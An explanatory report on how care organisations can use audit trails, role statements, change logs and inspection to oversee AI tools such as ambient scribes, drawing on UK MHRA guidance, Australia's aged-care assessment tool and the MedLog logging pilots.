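# Audit trails and inspection as oversight of AI tools in health and social care

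## What audit trails and inspection are, and why care organisations need them

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what did what, to which record and when. An organisation keeps one so that somebody can reconstruct events later. *Audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several definitions. The narrowest covers who accessed a computer system and what they did there. The others require a chronological record detailed enough to reconstruct the whole sequence of events behind an operation, from start to result. ACRP's *Audit Trail* gives the definition from the international guideline on running clinical trials, which covers both automated and manual actions and requires a record of who made each change, when and, where applicable, why.

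NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* distinguishes an audit trail, which is a series of records of computer events, from auditing, which is examining how an organisation controls its systems. The trail is one source of evidence for an audit, but a hospital can keep a trail for years without anyone auditing its systems.

Inspection means that someone outside the supplier (the company that makes or sells the tool) examines the tool itself: its records, data, settings and behaviour. Care organisations (hospitals, GP practices, care homes, councils, insurers) need both audit trails and inspection because AI tools now feed the records and decisions they answer for. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) is a letter to NHS chief executives, also signed by the head of the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator. It leaves NHS organisations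 responsible for deploying these products safely, whatever the regulator decides about them.

### Four kinds of tool

An ambient scribe records a conversation and drafts notes or letters from it. Kingston Council in London uses one from the company Beam for adult social care visits, which produces a transcript and a summary. According to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, social workers traditionally take few notes during a visit so that they can keep talking face to face, and may then need longer to write the report. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of English councils piloting scribes that summarise assessment meetings into standard templates. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the charity CARE, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects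 of data and AI, that put the number of councils using scribes in social care at 85. It also reports that 98% of GPs have access to a scribe through one digital platform, Accurx.

A deterioration score repeatedly estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern runs a model called BEACON that warns staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes logging BEACON for 114 days. The log collected 223,840 records from 212 patients, or about a thousand per patient, which is far more than anyone could read by hand.

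A fall sensor might be a camera or motion detector in a care-home bedroom that alerts night staff when it detects a fall. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a set of procedures for its staff, lists sensors and cameras that detect falls. In *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services in England, instead mentions home sensors that identify people *at risk* of falls. Detecting a fall is a different task from identifying who is at risk of one, though one device could do both.

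The last kind of tool recommends or decides how much funded care someone gets. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool sorts older people into funding levels for support at home. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), calls it a rules-based algorithm, and the health department insists it is not AI, as HelloCare (2025) reported. It is included here because assessors face much the same problem as with AI: they enter answers and get back a classification. Under current law they cannot replace that classification even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A May 2025 guide told assessors they could accept or adjust the result, but officials had already decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a Senate inquiry heard,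 as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* recounts.

### Why care is a harder case than most

Most organisations find out about their errors because somebody complains. A person with advanced dementia may never learn that a note about them is false, let alone complain about it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) points out that older people are often assessed when they are especially vulnerable, and may struggle to identify or challenge an unfair automated outcome. Where complaints are scarce, organisations have to rely more on records to find errors.

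Audit trails in care can also contain intimate information. Lobont (2026) writes in *Clear the fog*, for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, that tools in social care can monitor sleep, falls and toilet visits. A detailed log from such a tool records how somebody spends their nights, so logging everything intrudes on privacy in a way that it would not in a bank or a warehouse.

It is also unclear who would read the audit records. Lobont notes that most care providers are small and lack the back-office staff to vet a product before buying it, and many have only recently moved to digital care records. Sutton Council's procedures state that no statutory guidance covers AI in adult social care. Suppliers often run the tools on their own computers and hold the resulting records. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of the lack of control over externally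 hosted models, and tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This is sound advice, but a care home with no IT department will find it hard to follow.

### One home visit, three logs

An AI tool usually has at least three logs. An access log shows who opened or changed a person's record. An AI event log records each time the tool runs, with the version, user, input and output. A change log records updates to the tool's model, instructions, settings, features and permissions.

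Suppose a social worker visits an 82-year-old man to assess what help he needs at home, and uses a scribe. If everything works, the three logs would hold roughly the following.

| What happens | Access log | AI event log | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 23:10: the supplier moves the scribe to a new model | – | – | Old and new version, date, who approved the change |
| Tuesday 09:40: the social worker reads the man's file | Her name, his file, "viewed", time | – | – |
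| 10:05: she starts recording, with his agreement | – | User, client, start time, version | – |
| 10:58: she stops, and the scribe transcribes | – | Audio in, transcript out | – |
| 11:01: the scribe drafts a summary in the council's template | – | Transcript and template in, draft out | – |
| 14:20: she strikes out a wrong sentence about his medication | – | The edit, if the product captures edits | – |
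| 14:31: she copies the text into the council's case system | Her name, his file, "note created", time | Possibly nothing | – |
| 14:33: she signs the case note | Her name, the note, "signed", time | – | – |
| Thursday 09:15: her manager opens the note | Manager's name, the note, "viewed", time | – | – |

Anyone reading the access log alone would conclude that a social worker wrote and signed a full assessment in two minutes, because the log does not show that a scribe was used. Noori and colleagues observe the same problem in hospitals, where the audit logs of electronic health records timestamp staff activity but do not capture the use of AI models. Researchers have used these logs to study how clinicians work. There is no widely adopted standard for recording AI use, so Noori and colleagues propose a protocol called MedLog, which creates one record each time a model runs.

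The change log has a single entry, from two days before the visit. The log matters because people need a record of versions to debate properly whether last year's evidence still applies. Australia's health department defended its assessment tool by citing 22,000 live trials from 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool, EconoTimes reported.

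The council would probably hold the access log in its own case system, while the supplier may well hold the other two logs. To reconstruct the visit, someone needs all three logs, synchronised clocks, and an identifier that links the 11:01 draft to the 14:31 note.

### Five things a record might establish

People who ask for an audit trail tend to want it to settle several questions at once. In the home visit they would be hoping to establish that:

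1. the event happened, so that the scribe did run at 10:58 for this user and this client;
2. the record is complete, with no other recording that day missing from it;
3. the record is unaltered, with no entry changed or deleted since;
4. a person reviewed the output, meaning that the social worker read the draft before she signed;
5. the output was right, in that the summary matches what the man said and how he in fact lives.

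The signature at 14:33 proves that somebody using her account clicked a button, but not that she read the text. She may have read every line, or she may have rushed because she was late for the next visit. The struck-out sentence about medication is better evidence that she read the text, but only if the product recorded the edit. Even then, it doesn't show whether she read the sentences she left unchanged.

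A sound record is even less of a guarantee that the output was correct. CARE mentions erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation that entered people's official records. A complete, unaltered log with a genuine signature could still contain such a warning. BEACON provides a clearer example. Noori and colleagues found that the model's predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results grew older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not see this. Each misleading score was a valid log entry, and the researchers found the fault because they could compare the scores with what later happened to the patients.

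A care organisation therefore has to test each of the five claims separately, because confirming one is little evidence for the others.

### What inspection adds

A log contains only what someone set a system to record, but an inspector can ask for other information. After the home visit, an inspector might ask the supplier for the standing instructions that steer the scribe's language model, or play the scribe a staged conversation and compare its draft with what was said. They might also check which features are switched on, or ask the social worker what she really does between 14:20 and 14:33. None of this is in the table. However, an inspection covers only one day of the tool's use, while the logs run every day.

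The Australian case shows how much examining records can differ from examining a tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Ombudsman was examining hundreds of complaints about the assessment tool but was not directly investigating the algorithm, a distinction that critics thought close to absurd. The Ombudsman's October report went further, finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably and using the phrase "technological black box". The department had published information about its classification algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result. Whether an outsider with the same inputs can get the same output is a useful test of inspectability in general. The investigation did not test whether the tool's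 clinical results were correct, so it remained unknown how often older people got the wrong classification.

CQC inspects care services and expects them to monitor the AI they use, but it does not assess or approve specific technologies, so its visits are no substitute for inspecting the tool itself. Whether anyone may do that depends on the law and the contract with the supplier. The letter to NHS chief executives therefore calls for contracts that include rights to audit compliance and to manage changes in functionality, including when the AI model is updated.

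### When the job changes

In a hypothetical case, a council approves a scribe in March solely to summarise visits. In June an update adds a short list headed "Suggested next steps" to the end of every draft: refer to occupational therapy, review in six weeks, consider day care. The supplier mentions the change in one line of a release note. Social workers find the list handy. At first they delete it, but later they tidy it up and leave it in, and by October many start from the list when they decide what to do for the client.

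This is role expansion, which happens when a tool's actual use or influence grows beyond the role that the care organisation approved. It can come through a supplier's update, a user's own instructions or habit. The case is invented but plausible. A webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, described social work tools that already produce action points alongside their summaries. *AI transcription in social work records*, a comment by the law firm Browne Jacobson, highlights a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute that staff were using AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans.

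In health care, a change of this kind can alter a product's legal status. In the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for the clinician to check is not a medical device. One that offers "generated insights", with suggested diagnoses or treatment options, is a device, even if the screen shows a disclaimer. The MHRA also warns that suppliers may add such functions to a product over time. Suggesting day care may fall well short of making a product a medical device, in which case the council could be the only body with a reason to notice the change.

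Its logs would help only partly. The access log for October looks just like the one for March, with the same people signing the same kinds of note. The AI event log contains longer drafts with a new heading, but someone would have to compare them to notice. The change log includes the June update, if the supplier recorded it and the council can get the log. None of the logs records when a social worker began agreeing with the tool instead of making the decision. To call the list an expansion at all, the council must also be able to produce what it agreed to in March.

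## Writing down what the tool is approved to do

Suppose the only record the council can find from March is an email in which the head of service agrees to "the AI note-taking pilot". The council can't tell from this email whether the heading that appeared in June breaks the agreement. A list of next steps is arguably part of a note, and a busy team that likes the list will argue that it is.

To find out whether something recorded in a log was permitted, somebody has to compare the entry with an approval. This only works if the approval uses the same kinds of terms as the log, such as users, clients, inputs, outputs, versions and destinations. "Reduce the burden of paperwork" is a good reason to buy an AI scribe, but no log entry could conflict with it because logs have no field for reasons.

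### Intended purpose and approved role

Most buyers already have the supplier's own account of what the product is for, which looks as if it could serve as the record of approved uses. UK device law calls this the intended purpose. The MHRA explains that it is the use described in the manufacturer's promotional materials as well as in its labelling and instructions.

The supplier writes this account for all its customers and can change it by editing a web page. The care organisation writes the approved role for itself and may make it much narrower. A supplier might sell a scribe for any conversation in health or social care, while the council approves it only for assessing adults. A social worker who uses it in a child protection meeting is within the intended purpose but outside the approved role. She breaks no device law, but nobody at the council has considered what could happen if the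 scribe attributes a parent's words to a child.

A council might also decide to use the tool for something the supplier never claimed it could do and never tested, such as picking out clients at risk of malnutrition from visit summaries. For a medical device, regulators call this off-label use. The council's paperwork would be in order, but there would be no evidence that the tool works for this purpose.

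A care organisation therefore needs both texts, and should check that the role it approves falls within the supplier's stated purpose. In the July letter to NHS chief executives, NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to make sure that their organisations understand each product's intended purpose and capabilities, and review any change in functionality that may alter its regulatory status. They don't ask for a written statement of the narrower local role. NHS organisations must produce a safety case and a hazard log under the clinical safety standard DCB0160, and could put a role statement at the front of those documents.

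### The role statement

A role statement needs nine fields. The table shows them completed for the council's scribe as it stood in March, when social workers used it for assessments under the Care Act, the law that governs adult social care in England. The right-hand column gives an event that would contradict each field. A field needs rewriting if nobody can think of such an event.

| Field | What the council approves | What would contradict it |
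|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft a written summary of an assessment visit | The scribe runs during a staff supervision meeting |
| Users | Qualified social workers in the adult teams who have completed the training | It runs under a student's account |
| People it is used on | Adults whom the council is assessing, and carers present, if they agree to the recording | It records a 16-year-old |
| Inputs | Audio of the visit and the council's template, with no access to earlier case notes | A draft mentions a hospital stay that nobody brought up |
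| Outputs | A transcript, and a summary under the template's five headings | A sixth heading appears |
| Influence on the decision | Sets the default wording of the note. Informs the decision about care, but proposes no need, service or next step | A draft recommends day care |
| Actions it may take unaided | None. The social worker starts and stops each recording | A referral goes out that no user sent |
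| Systems it may write to | None. Staff copy the text into the case system themselves | The scribe's own account creates a case note |
| Version | Release, model, template and settings as tested on 3 March | Any of the four changes |

The council can get much of this information by questioning the supplier. NHS England lists some questions for buyers of scribes: whether the user has to start the recording by hand, whether the product captures more than one speaker, whether the screen shows "call to action" prompts such as recommended treatments, and whether the user controls what passes into other systems. The answers describe what the product can do, and the council still has to decide which of those functions to allow.

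Influence is the hardest field to fill in. A tool informs a decision when a person forms their own view and considers the output along with everything else. If the output stands unless somebody changes it, the tool sets the default. If the output takes effect whatever the person thinks, the tool makes the decision. Australia's aged-care assessment tool makes the decision, because assessors cannot replace its classification.

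An AI scribe is hard to place on this scale because it can act at two levels. Each sentence of its draft stays in the record unless the social worker deletes it, so the scribe sets the default for the record even when it is only supposed to inform the decision about care. A colleague who reads the note six months later has only the note to rely on. The table therefore gives both levels.

By contrast, a statement such as "The tool supports practitioners with recording and helps them to deliver better care" would allow a student to use the tool on a teenager's case, with full access to the case history, and receive a ranked list of services. Official language can be about as broad. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) is a press release that covers transcribing case notes, translation, searching case histories and "identifying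 gaps in support". That breadth suits an announcement about a whole class of tools, but a council that copied it into an approval would have approved nearly everything. The guidance it announced, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory, so councils still have no statutory wording to copy.

Even a precise statement of a tool's task can miss one of its effects. The same press release gives results from a pilot of an AI tool in Swindon's adult social care. Writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours, and the assessment conversation took thirty minutes instead of an hour and a half. The department does not explain why the conversation got shorter. Social workers may have spent less time typing, but they may also have asked fewer questions. In that case the tool changed the assessment as well as the paperwork,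 and a task field that mentions only drafting would have given nobody a reason to check.

A statement can also be too strict. If every corrected typo in the template counts as a new version, staff will soon treat the approval process as a nuisance and bypass it. Listing in advance the small changes a team manager may approve helps prevent this. Some restrictions also have drawbacks. Keeping the scribe out of the case system makes its limits easy to enforce, but NHS England wants scribes integrated with patient records, partly because copying and pasting introduces errors. A council could reasonably connect the two systems later, as long as it changes the statement first.

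### How a tool outgrows its role

A tool can leave its approved role by six routes, and it helps to sort them by who makes the change.

The supplier can change what the tool does by adding a feature, as with the June list of next steps. The care organisation can also change it through a setting. Suppose the product could always read earlier case notes, but that function was switched off, and an administrator switches it on because a team asked. The release number stays the same, but the tool now uses different inputs and produces different drafts.

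Many scribes accept free-text instructions about style or layout. NHS England warns that users may unintentionally use these to produce outputs beyond the tool's intended purpose, such as prompts to act or feedback on the practitioner's own performance. A social worker who types "and list any risks I missed" has turned the scribe into a decision aid for that visit. If she saves the instruction in a shared template, the scribe becomes a decision aid for the whole team.

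Other people can reuse the scribe's output for new purposes. A funding panel might start reading its summaries instead of full assessments, or a manager might use transcripts to appraise staff. The scribe would still be working as before, and its logs would show no problem because the new use happens elsewhere. The statement should therefore specify which decisions the output may inform, as well as what the output contains.

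The tool can spread to new users. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people, mainly patients and healthcare professionals. One respondent pointed out that current approvals assume clinicians will use AI for decisions within their own competence, and predicted that less experienced users would take it up without knowing its limits. This is one person's opinion in a small pilot study, but it is plausible given how shared logins spread in offices. The clients can change too. NHS England notes that scribes may cope less well with some accents and with speech disorders, so a council can learn little from a pilot among fluent English speakers about how a scribe will perform for clients with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke.

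Finally, staff might stop checking the tool's drafts. The software, users and clients stay the same, but drafts that people used to correct now go straight into the record. A written statement does least to prevent this kind of change, because it will still say that staff check the drafts.

Only a new feature and a changed setting would leave an entry in a change log. For the other four routes, the council has to compare its statement with what people do.

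### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Some of these changes also alter whether a health care scribe is legally a medical device. The MHRA's guidance of 29 July 2026, which applies in Great Britain, illustrates the distinction with nine products, four of them medical devices. Four of the nine can be read as successive stages in the development of a single scribe.

The tool starts out as a plain summariser. The supplier does not intend it to suggest anything beyond what was said in the room, so at this stage it is not a medical device (example 2).

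Now the supplier adds a button for "generated insights", such as possible diagnoses, and promotes it in the sales material. This function makes the scribe a medical device, even though the label still describes an administrative tool (example 6).

Removing the button returns the software to exactly what it was at the start. If the marketing team then writes on the website that the scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", that sentence makes it a medical device again (example 7).

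If the sentence is deleted and the scribe instead saves its transcripts to the record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them, its autonomy makes it a medical device (example 8). The MHRA's example combines two changes. The law firm Bristows considers them separately in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. It says the example implies, but does not confirm, that writing to the record without review would be enough on its own to make the scribe a medical device. Bristows thinks this is probably right, since it is hard to describe a product as helping a clinician with paperwork when no clinician is involved.

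A care organisation could detect the insights button by checking the outputs listed in a good role statement, and the test orders by checking the unaided actions. It could not detect the marketing claim from the role statement or any log, because the software and its use have not changed. It would have to read the supplier's website. That is a reason to file a dated copy of the supplier's claims with the role statement and to check the website again when the contract comes up for renewal.

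Once a scribe counts as a device, its risk class determines who checks it. Suppliers can themselves declare a product to be in Class I, the lowest class, but they need a certificate from an outside body for Class IIa and above. According to the MHRA, a scribe belongs in Class IIa if it estimates the probability that a patient has a disease and the supplier intends clinicians to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment. Adding such a feature to a Class I scribe can therefore mean that the supplier needs outside certification.

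#### Why a disclaimer does not settle it

Suppliers often write "not for diagnosis" at the bottom of the screen, but a general disclaimer can't legally cancel a claim they make or imply elsewhere, because the tool's intended purpose depends on everything they publish. The MHRA also ranks warnings like this as the weakest way to reduce risk, and expects suppliers first to design the product so that foreseeable misuse is difficult.

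However, this scheme has a gap that matters a good deal for role expansion. The MHRA accepts that misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose. If every doctor in a clinic learns to get diagnoses from a summarising scribe, the scribe can function as a device while remaining outside device law. The MHRA expects suppliers to prevent this by design but, as Bristows points out, it has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device. Bristows suggests two ways the expectation might still be enforced. The MHRA could treat a supplier's failure to limit the product as an implied medical claim, or the supplier could breach DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for suppliers, and lose its NHS customers. Both are a lawyer's conjecture for now. The clinic's own statement of what it approved is a more dependable check because it applies whatever the product's legal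 status.

### What the AI Airlock participants proposed

The MHRA had taken these questions to a wider group at a workshop on 5 February 2026, where people from industry, the NHS, universities and patient groups discussed products based on large language models. The workshop was part of the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, a regulatory sandbox in which regulators and companies work through real products together before the rules are settled. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which the MHRA published in June, records the participants' views and states that it is not MHRA policy.

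One of the two cases was TORTUS, a scribe whose supplier had declared it a Class I device. The difficulty was deciding exactly where help with documentation becomes help with a diagnosis. Participants noted that there is no established standard for benchmarking scribes, and that the more deeply TORTUS connects to patient records, the more serious its errors could be. They also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians who find the scribe accurate may stop checking its notes, even though the product depends on those checks as a safeguard.

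The other case was Numan, an online health care company with an AI health coach called Nu. The company presented Nu as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain customers' own blood test results. Participants felt that Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted someone's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They found wording alone a poor guide. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily lifestyle advice, but they thought it could count as medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. A role statement therefore has to name the people a tool is used on.

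Some of the participants' distinctions look shaky. They were inclined to count it as medical advice if a product told its user "You have this disease", but not if it told them "You may have this disease". Under the July guidance, a scribe that only suggests diagnoses to a doctor is a device. For products aimed at the public, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis, so a supplier would be unwise to rely on the word "may".

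Two of the proposals directly concern role expansion. Suppliers of products near the boundary could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why they believe the product is not a medical device and how they keep its functions from gradually expanding. The MHRA would not enforce the statement because it has no power over such products, and a supplier will probably describe its own product favourably. But a buyer could compare a dated statement with the next release, and a council could ask for one before signing a contract.

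The other proposal came from a worry that lay users may not know what a product has been validated to do, and so cannot tell when it goes beyond that. Participants suggested that the health system and outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors". A GP who regularly receives hospital letters might well notice that they have started to contain treatment suggestions. But the GP has no way of knowing whether the hospital approved those suggestions, and no obvious place to report them. Participants asked for a way to report devices used outside their intended purpose, perhaps modelled on how researchers report security flaws in software. A hospital could help by telling the practices that receive its letters what its scribe is supposed to do.

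### The dispute over summarising scribes

The July guidance changed the position for buyers. NHS England had previously told suppliers they needed Class I status to join its registry of scribes, and Bristows describes NHS England's earlier position as, in effect, treating all scribes as medical devices. Now a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The legislation has not changed. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, calls the guidance a clarification rather than a change of approach by the MHRA, and *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, welcomes the clarity.

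The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that scribes do more than take dictation. It calls them "inference machines" because they identify and prioritise information and select what is important enough to go into a summary, and it argues that these judgements can influence treatment. The College also complains that the guidance relies heavily on suppliers' stated intentions, so similar products could face different rules depending on how their makers market them. The MHRA's own example of two identical scribes that differ only in their slogans illustrates this problem. If a scribe outside the device rules contributes to harm, the College expects more of the responsibility to fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts.

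The MHRA reasons that a document can be useful in a clinical decision without having a medical purpose. It compares a scribe to software that reproduces a medical textbook on screen and software that summarises a meeting between specialists. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the guidance would remove ambiguity and speed up the use of lower-risk administrative tools, as quoted in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*.

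The textbook comparison is weak, because a digital textbook reproduces every page and a summary leaves things out. The meeting is a closer match, but there too someone has to choose what to omit, so the comparison assumes the answer to the question in dispute. If the summary omits a patient's passing remark about chest pain, the doctor who was in the room can notice, but a doctor who opens the record next month cannot. The MHRA's position therefore depends mostly on clinician review, and BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates are dismayed by a regime that relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

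In practice, the health service loses post-market surveillance. The maker of a medical device has to monitor it in use, investigate problems, send trend reports to the MHRA and report serious incidents. The maker of a summarising scribe outside the device rules has none of these duties under device law. The loss is smaller than it may sound, because Class I status rests on the supplier's own declaration and no independent body had necessarily tested these scribes before July either. The Airlock participants worried that people mistook Class I registration for a mark of quality. DCB0129 still applies to scribes in the NHS, and NHS England's registry still requires suppliers to explain how they monitor performance. But these are conditions of doing business with the NHS, and a regulator can't enforce them in the way it enforces device law.

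There is already some evidence of errors worth monitoring. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients' views, had found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. Stanciuc also wrote that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device, which seems to conflict with TORTUS's Class I declaration.

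The College does not want fewer scribes. Anne Kinderlerer, its lead for digital health, wants them built into patient records and able to help doctors order the right tests. She fears that light regulation now will lead to failures and then to harsher regulation. The July guidance would already class a scribe that ordered tests on its own as a medical device, so the disagreement is mainly about scribes that write summaries.

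On 6 August, eight days after the guidance came out, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, announced an investigation into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons. Hospitals are adopting scribes faster than their safety is being established, national work has concentrated on efficiency, and the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may be too immature to reveal emerging risks. The investigators will ask how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what the safety risks are, and how people understand accountability for those risks, locally and nationally. Mills & Reeve expects the investigation to include scribes that are not medical devices. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* explains that it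 also intends to take account of the recommendations in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The investigation covers acute hospital care for adults, which leaves out GP practices, care homes and the council with its list of next steps. HSSIB plans to report in summer 2027.

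## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

A role statement is only useful if somebody has kept records to check it against. The access log that most care organisations already keep does not record what went into the scribe or what came out, so it cannot be used to check the statement's entries on inputs, outputs or version. The organisation has to decide early to record more, because it cannot log the scribe's use after the fact.

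### The nine fields of MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a protocol for recording each run of a health care AI model. It is a good place to start because it lists specific fields to record, and health services in three countries have tried it. When the model starts, the software sends a first message recording the time, the model, the user, the patient and the inputs, so a run that crashes halfway still leaves a record. Later messages add the output and, perhaps weeks afterwards, what happened to the patient.

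The table shows the nine fields for one event from the home visit, the scribe's draft at 11:01. For each field, the right-hand column gives the entry in the council's role statement that the field could contradict.

| MedLog field | The 11:01 draft | Entry it could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, date and time, server, MedLog version | – |
| Model instance | The scribe's release number and the model installed on Sunday night | Version |
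| User identity | The scribe's drafting service, started from the social worker's account | Users |
| Target identity | The man's case number | People it is used on |
| Inputs | The transcript, the council's template and the supplier's standing instructions | Inputs |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Confidence scores for each passage of the transcript | – |
| Outputs | The draft, under five headings | Outputs |
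| Outcomes | Note signed at 14:33; care plan agreed three weeks later | Influence on the decision |
| User feedback | The social worker marks the sentence about medication as wrong | – |

The fields relevant to role expansion are the model, user, target, inputs, outputs and outcomes. In this example, the model field may already reveal a problem, because the council approved only the release it tested on 3 March and the supplier has since installed another.

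MedLog requires less in some of these fields than the council needs. It requires the identity of the software process that called the model, but the identity of the person behind that process only "when possible". A record could therefore comply while naming only "drafting service", which would not distinguish a student's use of the scribe from anyone else's. For places with little infrastructure, Noori and colleagues also allow a minimal version with just the header, model and outputs. A small care home might find this attractive, but without the user and target fields, its records would not show that new staff had started using a tool or that staff had started using it on different residents.

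Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in. A care plan comes weeks after a visit, and it depends on budgets, relatives and the social worker's judgement as well as on the note. Noori and colleagues suggest recording the strength of the link between each output and each outcome, which is honest but adds work.

### What the pilots found

| Place | What the tool does | Duration | Patients | Records |
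|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answers questions for a hospital's reports on sepsis care | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern the BEACON model recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, and MedLog recorded every calculation whether or not it set off an alarm. Staff had reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The records confirmed this, with 16.5% of all alarms coming in the first hour after admission. These early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. The unit therefore stopped sending doctors the alerts from that hour. This was a sensible use of the log, but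 it changed what the tool does, and anyone who later compares alert counts without knowing about the change will misread the drop.

The records also made it possible to measure BEACON's fault with old laboratory results. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the mean predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. Researchers had looked for this effect during development and found it minor, but they had excluded the periods with missing measurements, which is when it occurs.

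The records from the pilot in Ho Chi Minh City could not have revealed a fault like this. The pilot created a record only when the model's predicted probability passed 50% and raised an alert, so it recorded nothing when a patient got worse while the score stayed low. The records did show that alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, possibly because the training data contained few recovering patients. Logging only the alerts saves storage, but it removes the evidence of what a tool missed.

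In San Diego's pilot, a language model answered questions about patients' notes, and its repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 86.4% when the question was whether the patient had an infection. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The model in the New York pilot had a reported AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.646. This means that if one patient who missed an appointment and one who attended were picked at random, the model would give the higher risk to the patient who missed it about 65 times in 100. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

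The model did much worse in the evenings than on average, predicting that patients would miss 31.7% of appointments when they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments, against 5.9% at other times, and Noori and colleagues suspect that the model's calibration reflected the daytime majority. Severe weather also made the model's ranking worse, lowering the AUROC by up to 0.084.

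None of the four pilots tested for role expansion. No site compared its records with a statement of what the tool was approved to do, or made a deliberate change to see whether the log would reveal it. The closest case is the evening clinics, where a tool performed badly on people unlike most of those it usually scores. New York could also have run a proper test, because schedulers there may use a high score to telephone a patient, prioritise them for a follow-up or double-book their slot, and practice varies between departments. A clinic that moved from telephoning to double-booking would have changed the tool's role considerably, but the pilot analysed outreach calls and altered appointments, not overbooking.

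The Bern study came closest to measuring influence. Staff ordered lactate tests in 74% of the four-hour periods after a circulatory alarm, against 60% of comparison periods. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have independently recognised that the patient was sick. A council would face the same ambiguity if it found that most people whose draft suggested day care later received it.

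### What an event log misses

An event log records what a tool did, but a tool's role can grow before the tool does anything new. Suppose an administrator gives the scribe permission to write to the case system on 1 June, but no team uses it until August. The event log looks normal for two months, although the tool already has a power the council ruled out. Similarly, the log doesn't show a new button until someone presses it.

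Users never see the supplier's standing instructions to the language model. Adding a single line to them ("where appropriate, suggest services") could produce June's list of next steps without any change to the release number. MedLog includes prompts and instructions among the inputs to be recorded. But suppliers have a reason to leave them out, because detailed records could help a competitor reconstruct a proprietary prompt, as Noori and colleagues acknowledge.

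As a compromise, the supplier can log a fingerprint of the instructions, a short code that a standard formula computes from the text. If a single word changes, so does the code. The council cannot read the instructions from the fingerprint, but it can tell whether the version used for Tuesday's draft differs from the one it tested in March, and ask why if it does. The same method works for templates and settings files.

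The rest belongs in a change log, which the council should require in its contract because a supplier may otherwise keep only release notes. Each entry needs the old and new values, the time, the person who made the change, the person who approved it and the teams affected, so "Improved summaries" is not enough. For permissions and features, a weekly list of everything the tool can currently do is also useful, since somebody can compare it with the role statement in a few minutes without reading any client's record.

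### Tools that take several steps

Suppose the supplier now turns the scribe into an agent, a tool that carries out a series of steps by itself. The social worker still presses one button marked "Draft". The software then transcribes the audio, searches the man's earlier case notes, writes the summary, compares it with the council's eligibility criteria and prepares a referral to occupational therapy. If the council logs only the finished note, it will miss the search of the earlier notes, which the tool's role statement forbids.

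MedLog records each step separately. All the steps share a run number, and each record can also include the number of the step that triggered it, so an investigator can start from the referral and work backwards to the transcript. Records accumulate quickly. In San Diego, the system sampled seven answers to each question to take a majority vote, and it generated 63 records for a typical patient.

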